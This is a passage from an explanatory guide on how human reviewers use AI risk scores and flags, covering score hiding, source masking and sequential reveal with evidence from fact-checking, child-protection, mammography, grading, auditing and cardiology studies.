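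When the AI decided the confident cases, hiding the score on the rest lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's accuracy hardly varied with the score in this middle range, so knowing whether a statement scored 0.45 or 0.6 helped them little.

Giving people the average for a low, middle or high band worked as well as giving them the exact score. Someone who worries about anchoring on precise numbers could show broad bands without an obvious loss of accuracy. Reviewers could still defer to the band, though, and this experiment didn't measure how often they would have been right without it in cases where it was misleading.

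### Why people got too little from the scores

Participants gave the confident scores too little weight, the opposite of the automation bias in the mammography experiment. The main cause was overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the underuse of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. By contrast, professional radiologists in an earlier study trusted the AI too little but showed no sign of overconfidence. Results from amateurs checking facts may therefore be a poor guide to how experts will use a score.

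Seeing the score also made people try a little less hard. They spent 44.6 seconds on each statement, compared with 48.3 without it, and consulted outside sources for 63 percent of statements, down from 69 percent. The effect was larger when the AI was confident. In the first stage, people spent about 40 percent less time on statements scored 1 than on those scored 0.5.

People put in less effort when they saw the score, but this did little damage. The researchers estimate that the chance of people reaching the right answer from their own information alone fell by 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero. It fell by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated less than 25 percent likely to be true, but these were rare. The harm from reduced effort was much smaller than the benefit of seeing the score.

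Hiding the scores sacrifices more accuracy when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, with web access. Alone it was right 86.4 percent of the time, and they predict that people who saw its scores would be right 83 percent of the time. People who see no scores don't benefit from the better model, so if they remained at about 69 percent, hiding the scores would lower accuracy by around 14 points. This assumes that people would respond to the new model's scores as they did to the old one's. The best policy would leave only 13.9 percent of statements to people and would be 0.4 points more accurate than the model alone.

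### Child-protection trials

Child-protection agencies have tested withholding scores in real decisions. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. A model scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. The software showed the scores for randomly chosen households and withheld them for the others. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

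Children whose scores were available to the teams later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, a drop of 0.034 per child from an average of 0.166. This result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them. The evidence that the score protected children is therefore good but not conclusive.

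When the teams had the score, they chose differently among families with similar scores, but they did not investigate more families or shift towards families with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children sent to them by teams with the score, compared with 6 percent for teams without it. The investigators did not receive the score themselves, so this is fairly strong evidence that the teams with the score had chosen better.

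The score could improve decisions without making them follow the score more closely, probably because the model did not use the current allegation. It summarised a family's history, while the team had just heard the allegation read aloud. Staff could look up nearly all of the history themselves, but they had only minutes to make each decision. When they had the score, their notes more often mentioned other children, custody and changes over time. The score may have saved them some searching and left more time to consider how the new allegation fitted the family's past.

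The gains in Colorado came almost entirely from complicated cases, including those where the team's notes expressed uncertainty. In the fact-checking experiment, the score added almost nothing when the AI was uncertain. A score can be most useful when the reviewer is unsure and the model isn't, so a designer who plans to hide scores on "uncertain" cases needs to specify whether that means the reviewer is uncertain or the model is.

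Merely reminding staff to think about family history might have produced some of the benefit. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out, but evidence from an accidental, temporary loss of access to scores counts against it. Staff tried and failed to look up the score for 11 percent of the children assigned to have visible scores, and outcomes for these children resembled those in the group without scores.

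Automation looks less attractive here than in fact-checking. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule probably would not have done better than the teams that had the score. The model predicted removal to foster care, but the teams had to decide whether an investigation was lawful and likely to help, and even an accurate prediction of removal isn't enough to decide that.

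A second randomised trial found similar effects on outcomes. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later maltreatment referrals.

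Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors acted more on high scores, so the two trials do not support a single explanation of how scores help. The trials also measured success differently. Later referrals could fall because there is less maltreatment, or because people are less likely to notice and report it once a child has moved to a new home. In Colorado, access to the score had no clear effect on repeat referrals, which Grimon and Mills consider a noisier measure than hospital records. The trials' agreement is encouraging but would be more convincing if both had tracked injuries.

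### Smaller effects and evidence from judges

The benefits of showing the score may not last. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States whose software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The study used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person on one referral. When teams could see the score, they investigated fewer low-risk referrals and more often chose a less intrusive response. The effects were small, did not extend to high-risk referrals, and faded over time.

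This study suggests that a trial lasting a year or so could overstate what an agency would lose by hiding the score permanently, although it was not randomised and measured decisions instead of harm to children. Grimon and Mills likewise found no benefit for children first referred in the last quarter of their trial. They attribute this to the short time left to observe hospital visits, an explanation that is plausible but hard to check.

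Staff may also ignore some of the scores they see. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. Hiding those scores would presumably change little, which fits the fact-checking result. But caseworkers could be wrong to ignore a middling score if they would otherwise have assumed that the risk was very high or very low.

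Courts provide less evidence of this kind. Grimon and Mills note that a randomised study by Imai and colleagues covered only one judge. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Their working-paper version found that risk scores did not increase violent reoffending before trial, but it found signs of a small increase in non-violent reoffending. These findings neither support hiding scores from judges nor show that displaying them improves public safety.

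### When the score itself was wrong

The case for showing scores would be weaker if people followed wrong ones blindly. Allegheny County accidentally created a test of this after it introduced its screening tool in August 2016. A fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so call-screening staff sometimes saw a different score from the correct one. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

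De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff sent on almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, but only about 30 percent of the others. They sent on 66 percent of all cases that showed the "mandatory" flag, and 57 percent of those that showed it by mistake. Overriding the flag required a supervisor's approval, so staff were evidently willing to make an extra effort when they disagreed with it.

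The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalysed the data in a later paper with the same title (2022). They found that when a fault had removed a flag, staff sent the case on about as often as when the flag appeared. They also found some sign of automation bias when a flag appeared by mistake. Those cases were more likely to go forward, and investigations of them were less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. But there were only 41 such cases, too few for a firm conclusion.

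The fault depended partly on the features of the case, which limits what these comparisons can prove. Families whose scores were too low may have looked more worrying for other reasons, so staff might have sent those cases on without consciously correcting anything. The comparisons do show that staff did not simply follow the displayed score.

They could also catch errors by checking the score against the caller's account and the county's records, which contained the correct history even when the model had received zeros. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether staff who started later would do as well, which can't be determined from the data. The readers in the mammography experiment, who often followed wrong suggestions, had only the image to check them against. The difference suggests that a visible score is safer when reviewers have another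 source of information and enough experience to use it.

Even an accurate score could mislead a reviewer who took it as a measure of danger when it predicted something else. Allegheny's first tool displayed the higher of two predictions, one for removal to foster care and one for another referral. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the county later dropped the referral prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

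### What the trials leave open

The Colorado trial compared a visible score with no score. Teams heard the whole allegation before they looked at the score, but did not record a decision first. Baron and colleagues gave supervisors the score together with the case records. Neither trial tested a score that appears only after a first verdict, so the results are evidence against hiding a score permanently, but not against delaying it. Staff in the Allegheny study also saw the score before they decided, so that study didn't test a delayed score either.

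These trials also differ from a monitor's queue in that the referrals the Colorado teams discussed were not selected by the model, so teams without the score had no hint of what it was. A reviewer working through flagged cases knows at least that each one exceeded the threshold. If the reviewer also knows the PPV, removing the score from view hides only how the flagged cases' scores differ. A reviewer who knows neither the PPV nor that the cases were flagged loses much more information.

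### When hiding costs little and when it costs a lot

Hiding the score reduces accuracy only slightly if the cases that reach reviewers have similar scores, or if the model decides the clear cases and sends reviewers only the uncertain ones. The loss is also small when reviewers have the same evidence as the model and enough time and skill to use it, because the score then adds little to what they would find themselves. The same is true if reviewers already ignore the score, or if it measures something other than what they have to decide. In these situations, even a modest bias is reason enough to hide the score.

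Hiding the score loses a lot of accuracy when people must decide every case, the scores vary widely, and the model either is more accurate than its reviewers or uses records they cannot see or have no time to read. If reviewers can also check the score against their own evidence, as Allegheny's staff could, wrong scores are likely to do less harm, which strengthens the case for showing scores. A designer who still needs independent verdicts under these conditions should hide the score only until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, or combine the verdict with the score statistically, so that the decision still uses the model's information.

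## Hiding whether a person or a machine made the judgement

Source masking hides only whether a person or a machine made a judgement, so it removes much less information than hiding a score does. A cardiologist who sees a first estimate of a patient's heart function can still use it without knowing whether it came from a technician or a computer.

Hiding the source of a judgement is worthwhile if reviewers would otherwise follow it too readily, or discount it, because a machine made it. Hiding the source prevents both errors, but not anchoring, because reviewers still see the score.

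Masking also requires that reviewers receive judgements from both people and models. If they know that every judgement in their queue comes from a model, removing the label doesn't hide the source. The method suits settings where people and models do the same job, such as a fraud team that receives referrals from both colleagues and a model.

### A panel that knew who had raised the case

A large breast screening trial compared how experts treat flags from colleagues and from a machine. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which took place at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram, and neither radiologist could see the other's reading or the AI's. If any of the three judged the mammogram abnormal, a consensus panel of two radiologists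 discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The panel members were not necessarily the radiologists who had first read the mammogram.

A 2025 follow-up analysis in *Radiology* covers 54,991 of the women and sorts the panels' decisions by who or what had flagged the case. The first two percentage columns in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* The last column is their product, which is the share of all flagged women in whom the trial found cancer.

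| Who flagged the mammogram | Panel recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancer found among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28% |

The panels recalled 86 of the 1,886 women whom only the AI had flagged, and 263 of the 1,858 whom only one radiologist had flagged. Tests found 19 cancers among the 86 women and 9 among the 263. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the gap is smaller but still large for invasive cancers alone, at 13 percent of the women recalled after an AI flag and 3.1 percent of those recalled after a radiologist's.

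The panels knew where each flag came from. They could see the AI's score for every mammogram and, when the AI had found something, an outline of the spot and a score for it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in another programme, where the first readers could not see the AI's results but those at the consensus meeting could.

The researchers suggest in the follow-up that radiologists rely less on the AI than on each other. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the cases differ in more than their labels. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, two radiologists had already looked at it and seen nothing suspicious. The researchers acknowledge that the signs of cancer in these mammograms may be hard for radiologists to see, in which case a panel of radiologists would have trouble seeing them under any label.

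The panel also knew that two radiologists had judged the mammogram normal, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made a "no" more likely. When only one radiologist had flagged the case, one other radiologist and the AI had judged it normal. Part of the gap may therefore reflect panels' trust in their colleagues' negative readings rather than distrust of the AI's positive ones.

The high cancer rate among recalled women also doesn't show that the panels dismissed too many of the AI's flags. Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer it puts above 2 percent, whoever raised the case. Of 1,000 AI-only flags, 950 look harmless and 50 look alarming, each with a 20 percent chance of cancer. Of 1,000 flags from a single radiologist, 850 look harmless and 150 are borderline, each with a 3 percent chance. The panel recalls 5 percent of the AI's cases and finds cancer in 20 percent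 of those, and it recalls 15 percent of the radiologist's cases and finds cancer in 3 percent of those. These figures are close to the real ones, even though this imaginary panel applies the same threshold to both sources.

Better evidence would come from the women whom the panels did not recall. Some may have developed symptoms of cancer before their next screening, and the researchers planned to count these cancers once enough time had passed. A higher rate among women whom only the AI had flagged would make it much more likely that the panels had been too quick to dismiss the AI's flags.

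### The same judgement under two labels

Experiments can isolate the effect of the label by keeping the judgement the same and changing only its stated source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithmic grading system had.

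The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the pupil's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. A list showed the teachers which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

In the harsh version, the teachers' marks missed the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points under the human label and 1.6 under the AI label, which is 0.2 points, or 14 percent, higher. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and experience, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.3 points, or 22 percent of the error under the human label. In the lenient version, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with anything from the AI label lowering the error by 0.6 points to raising it by 0.4.

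Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the harsh mark stand mainly because they saw the AI as competent. The evidence for this is weak. In both versions, teachers on average rated the algorithm as less able than the human colleague, and they gave these ratings only after marking. The effect of the label is better supported, because the researchers assigned labels at random. The effect appeared mostly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

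If the same pattern holds outside schools, an AI label would matter most for negative judgements, and a monitor's flag is nearly always negative. Reviewers would then be a little more likely to uphold a wrong accusation if they knew that a machine had made it.

Hiding the source would have left most of the teachers' error in place. Even under the human label, they missed the fair mark by 1.4 points when the right answer required only counting. Hiding the label could have removed at most the additional 0.2 or 0.3 points. All the teachers saw a mark of 5, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring on it.

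Auditors have shown the opposite tendency. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that auditors gave evidence against a client's figures less weight when it came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes how 170 auditors received the accounts of a fictional bank that appeared to have set aside too little for bad loans, overstating its earnings by $28 million. Each auditor saw the same evidence of this, from either in-house specialists or an AI system, and then proposed a correction to the accounts.

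Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, ran a similar experiment with 98 audit managers. The client was a fictional insurer, again with $28 million in dispute, and the evidence came with either a brief or a detailed explanation. The table gives the average correction in millions of dollars. A smaller correction means the auditor gave the firm's own evidence less weight.

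| Client and condition | Evidence from a human specialist | Evidence from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, client used a structured method | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| Bank, client relied on staff judgement | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Insurer, brief explanation | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Insurer, detailed explanation | 15.7 | 16.7 |

In the bank experiment, the AI label cut the correction by more than 40 percent when the client had used a structured, data-driven method. When the client had relied on its staff's judgement, the label made little difference. The analysis left out 29 people who had misremembered whether the evidence came from a person or an AI, or how the client had made its estimate. If they are included, the contrast between the two methods is not statistically significant.

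The insurance experiment has a different weakness, its small sample of about 25 people in each condition. Its results suggest that auditors rely on the label when they have little else to judge the evidence by. A fuller explanation might therefore reduce their reliance on the label even without masking. But it would also make masking harder, because a page of reasoning contains more clues about who or what wrote it than a single figure does.

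Neither experiment had a right answer, so the auditors who discounted the AI were not necessarily wrong. Only 4 percent of those in the bank experiment had ever worked with an AI system on an audit, and caution about an unfamiliar tool is reasonable. But they received the same assurances about the AI's accuracy and reliability as other auditors received about human specialists.

Later experiments suggest that the discounting depends partly on how auditors feel about their own skills. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments from a paper in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, in which auditors received advice from specialists who had used AI. The researchers wrote for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that auditors who had just thought about their weakest skills were more likely to discount advice that relied heavily on AI, while those who had thought about their strongest skills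 did not discount it. In the second experiment, auditors who thought about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than a neutral group did. The specialist's qualifications and conclusions were the same in every condition, so the quality of the advice does not explain these differences.

Other people show no aversion to machine judgements, or even prefer them. The Wisconsin School of Business reports an experiment in which financial managers responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted a value nearly 20 percent closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and gave them varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had produced the answers.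 They showed no systematic preference for the human answers.

The studies may disagree because some ask people to evaluate advice and others ask them to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates the two situations and finds a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. This could explain why Antoniou's participants, who only evaluated answers, showed no aversion, but not why the financial managers were more willing to accept the machine's evidence.

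The effect of an AI label therefore varies with the profession, the task and the direction of the error, so a manager can't safely assume that staff will trust a machine too much or too little. Training staff to be more sceptical would help the Greek teachers but make the auditors' judgements worse. A manager can mask the label without knowing the direction of the bias.

### A trial that hid the source

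A trial at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, published in 2023, hid from practising cardiologists whether a person or a machine had made the first estimate of a patient's ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors use this number to decide, for example, whether a patient might need an implanted defibrillator. Normally a sonographer, an ultrasound technician, makes the first estimate by tracing the chamber's outline on an ultrasound recording. A cardiologist then checks the tracing and adjusts it if necessary.

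The researchers randomly assigned 3,495 recordings to a first reading by AI (1,740) or by one of 25 sonographers (1,755). Ten cardiologists then made the final readings in their usual software, where they saw the full recording and one set of tracings.

To hide the source, the researchers had to make the AI's work look like a sonographer's. The AI could trace every frame of every heartbeat, which no sonographer would have time to do, so the software displayed its tracings for only one representative beat. Sonographers sometimes trace the chamber from one angle and sometimes from two, so the researchers gave the AI's readings the same mix. The cardiologists also worked at a separate workstation and at a different time from the sonographers.

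| | AI first reading | Sonographer first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed it at all | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Cardiologist changed it by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average change | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Change moved the patient across the 35 percent threshold for considering a defibrillator | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Cardiologist's median time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

The cardiologists made substantial changes to the AI's readings much less often than to those made by people. Because they mostly did not know which readings were the AI's, the difference must come almost entirely from the readings themselves rather than from deference to the machine.

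Reviewers might leave a neat but wrong tracing uncorrected, so needing fewer corrections doesn't prove that a reading is more accurate. The researchers therefore compared the final readings with those other cardiologists had made when the hospital first treated the patients. The average difference was 6.3 points in the AI group and 7.2 in the sonographer group. This supports the view that the AI's first readings were better, although the other cardiologists' readings were imperfect.

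In the same comparison, cardiologists who did not know the source still stayed close to the number they were given, as the teachers did with their mark of 5. Their final readings were within 3 or 4 points of the first readings on average, but 6 or 7 points from the independent earlier ones. The researchers describe this as an anchoring effect, which masking did not prevent.

The Los Angeles trial can't show whether doctors trust AI more when they don't know that it is AI, because every cardiologist in it worked with the source hidden. Comparing it with the Stockholm trial can't show this either, because measuring a heart chamber is a very different task from spotting a tumour. A third group of recordings, with the source displayed, would have shown how the label affects doctors' trust.

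### Checking that reviewers could not tell

Hiding a label works only if reviewers can't recognise the source without it. To check this, the Los Angeles researchers asked the cardiologists after each recording whether they thought the first reading came from AI or a sonographer, or were unsure. The cardiologists guessed correctly for 1,130 recordings, guessed wrongly for 845 and were unsure about 1,520.

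The blinding index turns these answers into a single number:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "unsure"

For the whole trial, this is (1,130 − 845) ÷ 3,495, or about 0.08. The index is 1 if reviewers always identified the source correctly and 0 if correct and wrong guesses were equally common, as they would be if reviewers were guessing at random. Researchers usually consider an index between −0.2 and 0.2 good blinding. In the Chinese trial of brain ultrasound described earlier, the index was about 0.02.

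The index would be 0.08 if cardiologists recognised the source in 8 percent of cases and, in the rest, were unsure or guessed right and wrong equally often. If knowing the source changed their decision in one case out of ten, recognition at this rate would affect fewer than one case in a hundred, far too few to explain the 10-point difference in substantial changes.

The blinding was still not perfect. When the cardiologists guessed, they were right 57 percent of the time, which is probably more than luck given nearly 2,000 guesses. The index looks better than this because it counts "unsure" answers in the total. That is reasonable if unsure reviewers have no idea, but some people say they are unsure when they have a fairly strong suspicion. An organisation can also ask unsure reviewers to name the more likely source, and compare the two results.

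The index should be calculated separately for each source, as the researchers did. They found 0.088 for the AI's readings and 0.075 for the sonographers'. If reviewers had instead recognised half of the AI's readings from some quirk of style, and had no idea about the rest or about any of the sonographers' readings, the index would be 0.5 for the AI and 0 for the sonographers. Their average, 0.25, would understate how often reviewers recognised the AI's readings.

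A strongly negative index is also a failure, because reviewers usually mistake the machine's work for a person's, or the reverse, and that false belief may still influence them. If they answer "AI" every time, the index is 1 for the AI's judgements and −1 for the human ones. They can't tell the sources apart, but because they take every judgement to be a machine's, any bias they have against machines also affects how they treat their colleagues' work.

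The index is also worth calculating for each reviewer. If one cardiologist out of ten had recognised every source and the other nine had recognised none, the overall index would have been 0.1, well within the usual limits, but that cardiologist's patients would not have benefited from the masking.

Reviewers should give their guess after the verdict, because asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues. But the verdict can then influence the guess. A cardiologist who believes that AI is accurate may answer "AI" whenever a reading needs no correction. If the AI really is more accurate, this produces a positive index even when the style of the readings offers no clue to their source. In the Los Angeles trial, the results tended to favour the AI whether cardiologists thought the first reader was an AI, thought it was a sonographer or were unsure, so it is less likely that their suspicions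 produced the result.

### What gives the source away

The style of a judgement and its amount of detail can identify its source. The Los Angeles researchers withheld most of what the AI could produce for this reason. Clinical guidelines recommend measuring the ejection fraction over several heartbeats, which an AI can do easily and a busy sonographer often can't. The cardiologists therefore judged a reduced version of the AI, and a version that didn't need disguising might have helped them more. The Stockholm panels received outlines and scores from the AI. To disguise these as a radiologist's opinion, the researchers would have had to remove them or ask radiologists to produce the same.

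Timing is easier to disguise. The sonographers took a median of 119 seconds to trace each recording, while a model can return its result almost immediately. If a queue displays each judgement as soon as it is ready, reviewers will soon learn that the instant ones come from the machine. Releasing all judgements after the same delay removes this clue, but it is only suitable when cases are not urgent.

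Errors are a harder problem, because people and machines tend to make different ones. Goulas and colleagues had an AI model grade similar exercises to check that the mistakes they attributed to an AI were plausible. In written work, an invented reference is a well-known sign of a language model. Boos cites an analysis that found more than 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An organisation could remove such errors before the reviewer sees them, but catching errors is usually the reviewer's job. A reviewer who never sees the machine's mistakes will also think it more reliable than it is.

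The type of case can also reveal whether a person or the AI flagged it. If the AI tends to flag mammograms on which radiologists see nothing, a panel that sees nothing on a flagged mammogram can guess that the AI flagged it. A fraud team may notice that colleagues refer claims with a suspicious story, while the model refers claims with an odd combination of figures. Better formatting can't hide this clue because it is in the case itself, which the reviewer needs to see.

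Scientific journals have the longest experience with these problems, because they have tried for decades to hide authors' identities from referees. Under Boos's proposal for a health-sciences journal, software would remove names, affiliations, email addresses and acknowledgements, which often reveal who funded the work, and would clear the file's author and company fields. It would also replace authors' citations of their own papers with a neutral marker, so that referees could still see how much the authors cite themselves.

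Software can't reliably remove phrases such as "in our previous work" without damaging the scientific content, so those would go to an editor, who would not know the authors' names either. The system would keep the original manuscript locked until the editor had decided to publish it, so the masking would not depend on anyone's discretion.

Boos has not yet tested this design. Even thorough editing leaves a paper's subject and methods intact, and referees can often identify an author with a web search. Hiding whether the author is a person or a machine may be easier in one respect, since a web search for earlier work might not reveal which it is. But style and typical errors would still provide clues after the name is removed.

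### When the source is worth knowing

Source masking shows reviewers a judgement without telling them whether a person or a machine made it. This loses no useful information if both sources are equally reliable. If one is much more reliable, masking prevents reviewers from giving its judgements more weight.

The Stockholm figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the panels had learned only how many of the three readers had flagged a mammogram. For mammograms with one flag, masking would have merged groups with detected-cancer rates of 0.5 and 1.0 percent, losing little information. But for those with two flags, it would have merged groups with rates of 1.4 and 9.7 percent, and the panel would have known only the average, about 5.6 percent.

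The panels knew the source of each flag, and they recalled 57 percent of the women whom both radiologists had flagged but only 39 percent of those whom the AI and one radiologist had flagged. It is far from clear that they used this information well, though they could also see the images and may have had good reasons in individual cases. Masking the source might have led them to treat the two groups more evenly, while telling them the two cancer rates might have led them to recall more women from the group with more cancer.

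Source masking can happen by accident, as it does in peer review. Boos cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, largely without disclosure. Boos also cites research showing that language models give papers higher and less varied ratings than human referees do, and that AI-assisted reviews raise a paper's chance of acceptance. Editors who don't know which reviews came from a model can't adjust for the inflated ratings, so papers that happened to get an AI reviewer will benefit.

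Boos's own design doesn't hide the source from anyone. The editor would see the AI's assessments labelled and separate from the human ones. This makes sense for someone who has to combine several judgements and can learn how reliable each source is. The argument for hiding the source is stronger when the reviewer judges one case at a time, gets little feedback and has no track record for either source.

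An organisation that already mixes human and machine judgements can test whether the source label matters without deceiving anyone. The experiments with teachers and auditors used false labels, which is acceptable for invented cases but not for real patients or claimants. For a live queue, the random split described earlier works as well with source labels as with flags. Suppose reviewers uphold 60 percent of the machine's judgements when they know the source and 70 percent when they don't, but uphold 75 percent of their colleagues' judgements either way. The label would then be lowering acceptance of the machine's judgements by 10 percentage points, and the organisation could use later outcomes to check whether those judgements were right.

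The test is more informative if reviewers record an opinion both before and after they see the judgement, because it then measures how much each person's opinion changes. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used this method with 372 Danish doctors, who made decisions about urinary tract infections before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. The researchers presented the signal as either an AI prediction or the result of a common dipstick test, and kept its accuracy the same under both labels. If the accuracy had differed, doctors who preferred one label might have been right that its source was more accurate.

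If the label matters and the sources differ in reliability, the organisation can replace the label with the information it carries. Instead of "flagged by the AI and one radiologist", the screen could show that about one in ten women with this pattern of flags turned out to have cancer. The reviewer would get the evidence without the cue that triggers trust or distrust, but might anchor on the figure. The rates should come from long-term follow-up of every flagged case. In Stockholm, only women whom the panels recalled had further tests, so any reluctance to act on the AI's flags would also have made those flags look less accurate than they were.

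## Having reviewers judge first and see the score afterwards

In sequential reveal, the reviewer judges the case without the flag or the score, then sees both and may change the verdict. The organisation gets an independent first verdict, and the reviewer can still use the model's information, so this should lose less accuracy than hiding the score permanently.

### What happens at each step

1. The reviewer opens the raw case, such as a claim, a scan or a transcript. The screen shows no flag, score or explanation, and the order of the queue gives no hint of them.
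2. The reviewer records a verdict and how confident they are in it. The software locks both, so nobody can erase or alter them later.
3. The software shows the model's output.
4. The reviewer keeps or changes the verdict and gives a reason. The software stores the final verdict beside the first one.

Psychologists call a similar sequence the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction and explanation, and predicted again. The study of Danish doctors described earlier used the same before-and-after method.

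The first verdict shows how accurate reviewers are without help. If nothing about the queue revealed the flag, the monitor could not have influenced the verdict, so it is also fair evidence of whether the monitor was right. An organisation can then combine the verdict with the monitor's judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that keeping human and AI judgements independent, with a second person to break ties, beat using the AI as an adviser in all ten datasets it examined.

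Reviewers should state their confidence before they see the AI's score, because people who have seen an AI's answer rarely admit doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. When money was at stake, the figures were 39 and 7 percent. An organisation that asks about confidence only after showing the score will have trouble telling which cases were hard.

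The written reason helps an auditor judge whether a reviewer made a revision after checking the file ("The model pointed to a second bank account, which I then found in the file") or deferred to the model ("The score was high").

Comparing the first and final verdicts also shows whether the score improved reviewers' judgement or only changed how readily they uphold a case. Signal detection theory separates the two:

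d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the reviewer's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that they uphold. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means that the reviewer is better at telling bad cases from harmless ones, and a lower c means that they need less evidence to uphold a case. Suppose the earlier queue of 1,000 flags, 100 of them correct, gives these results:

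| | Bad cases upheld | Harmless cases upheld | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Final verdict | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 |

After seeing the score, reviewers catch 15 more bad cases but also uphold 90 more harmless ones. They are no better at telling the two apart, just more willing to uphold cases. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, this is still an improvement, but the organisation could probably have achieved it by telling reviewers to be stricter.

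In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a shift of this kind among 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. People given an AI recommendation were about as accurate overall but required less evidence. People who used AI tools to explore the evidence, without a recommendation, kept roughly the same standard as people with no AI. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to professional reviewers. But the study shows that an organisation that tracks only accuracy can miss a change in who gets accused.

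### The forensic version

Forensic scientists developed their own form of sequential reveal, partly because of a mistaken fingerprint identification. FBI examiners declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. A database search had flagged Mayfield's print as similar, and the examiners compared the two side by side without first analysing each alone. An official review concluded that this had probably encouraged circular reasoning, in which features of the suspect's print influence what an examiner sees in the crime-scene mark. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly in response to that finding.

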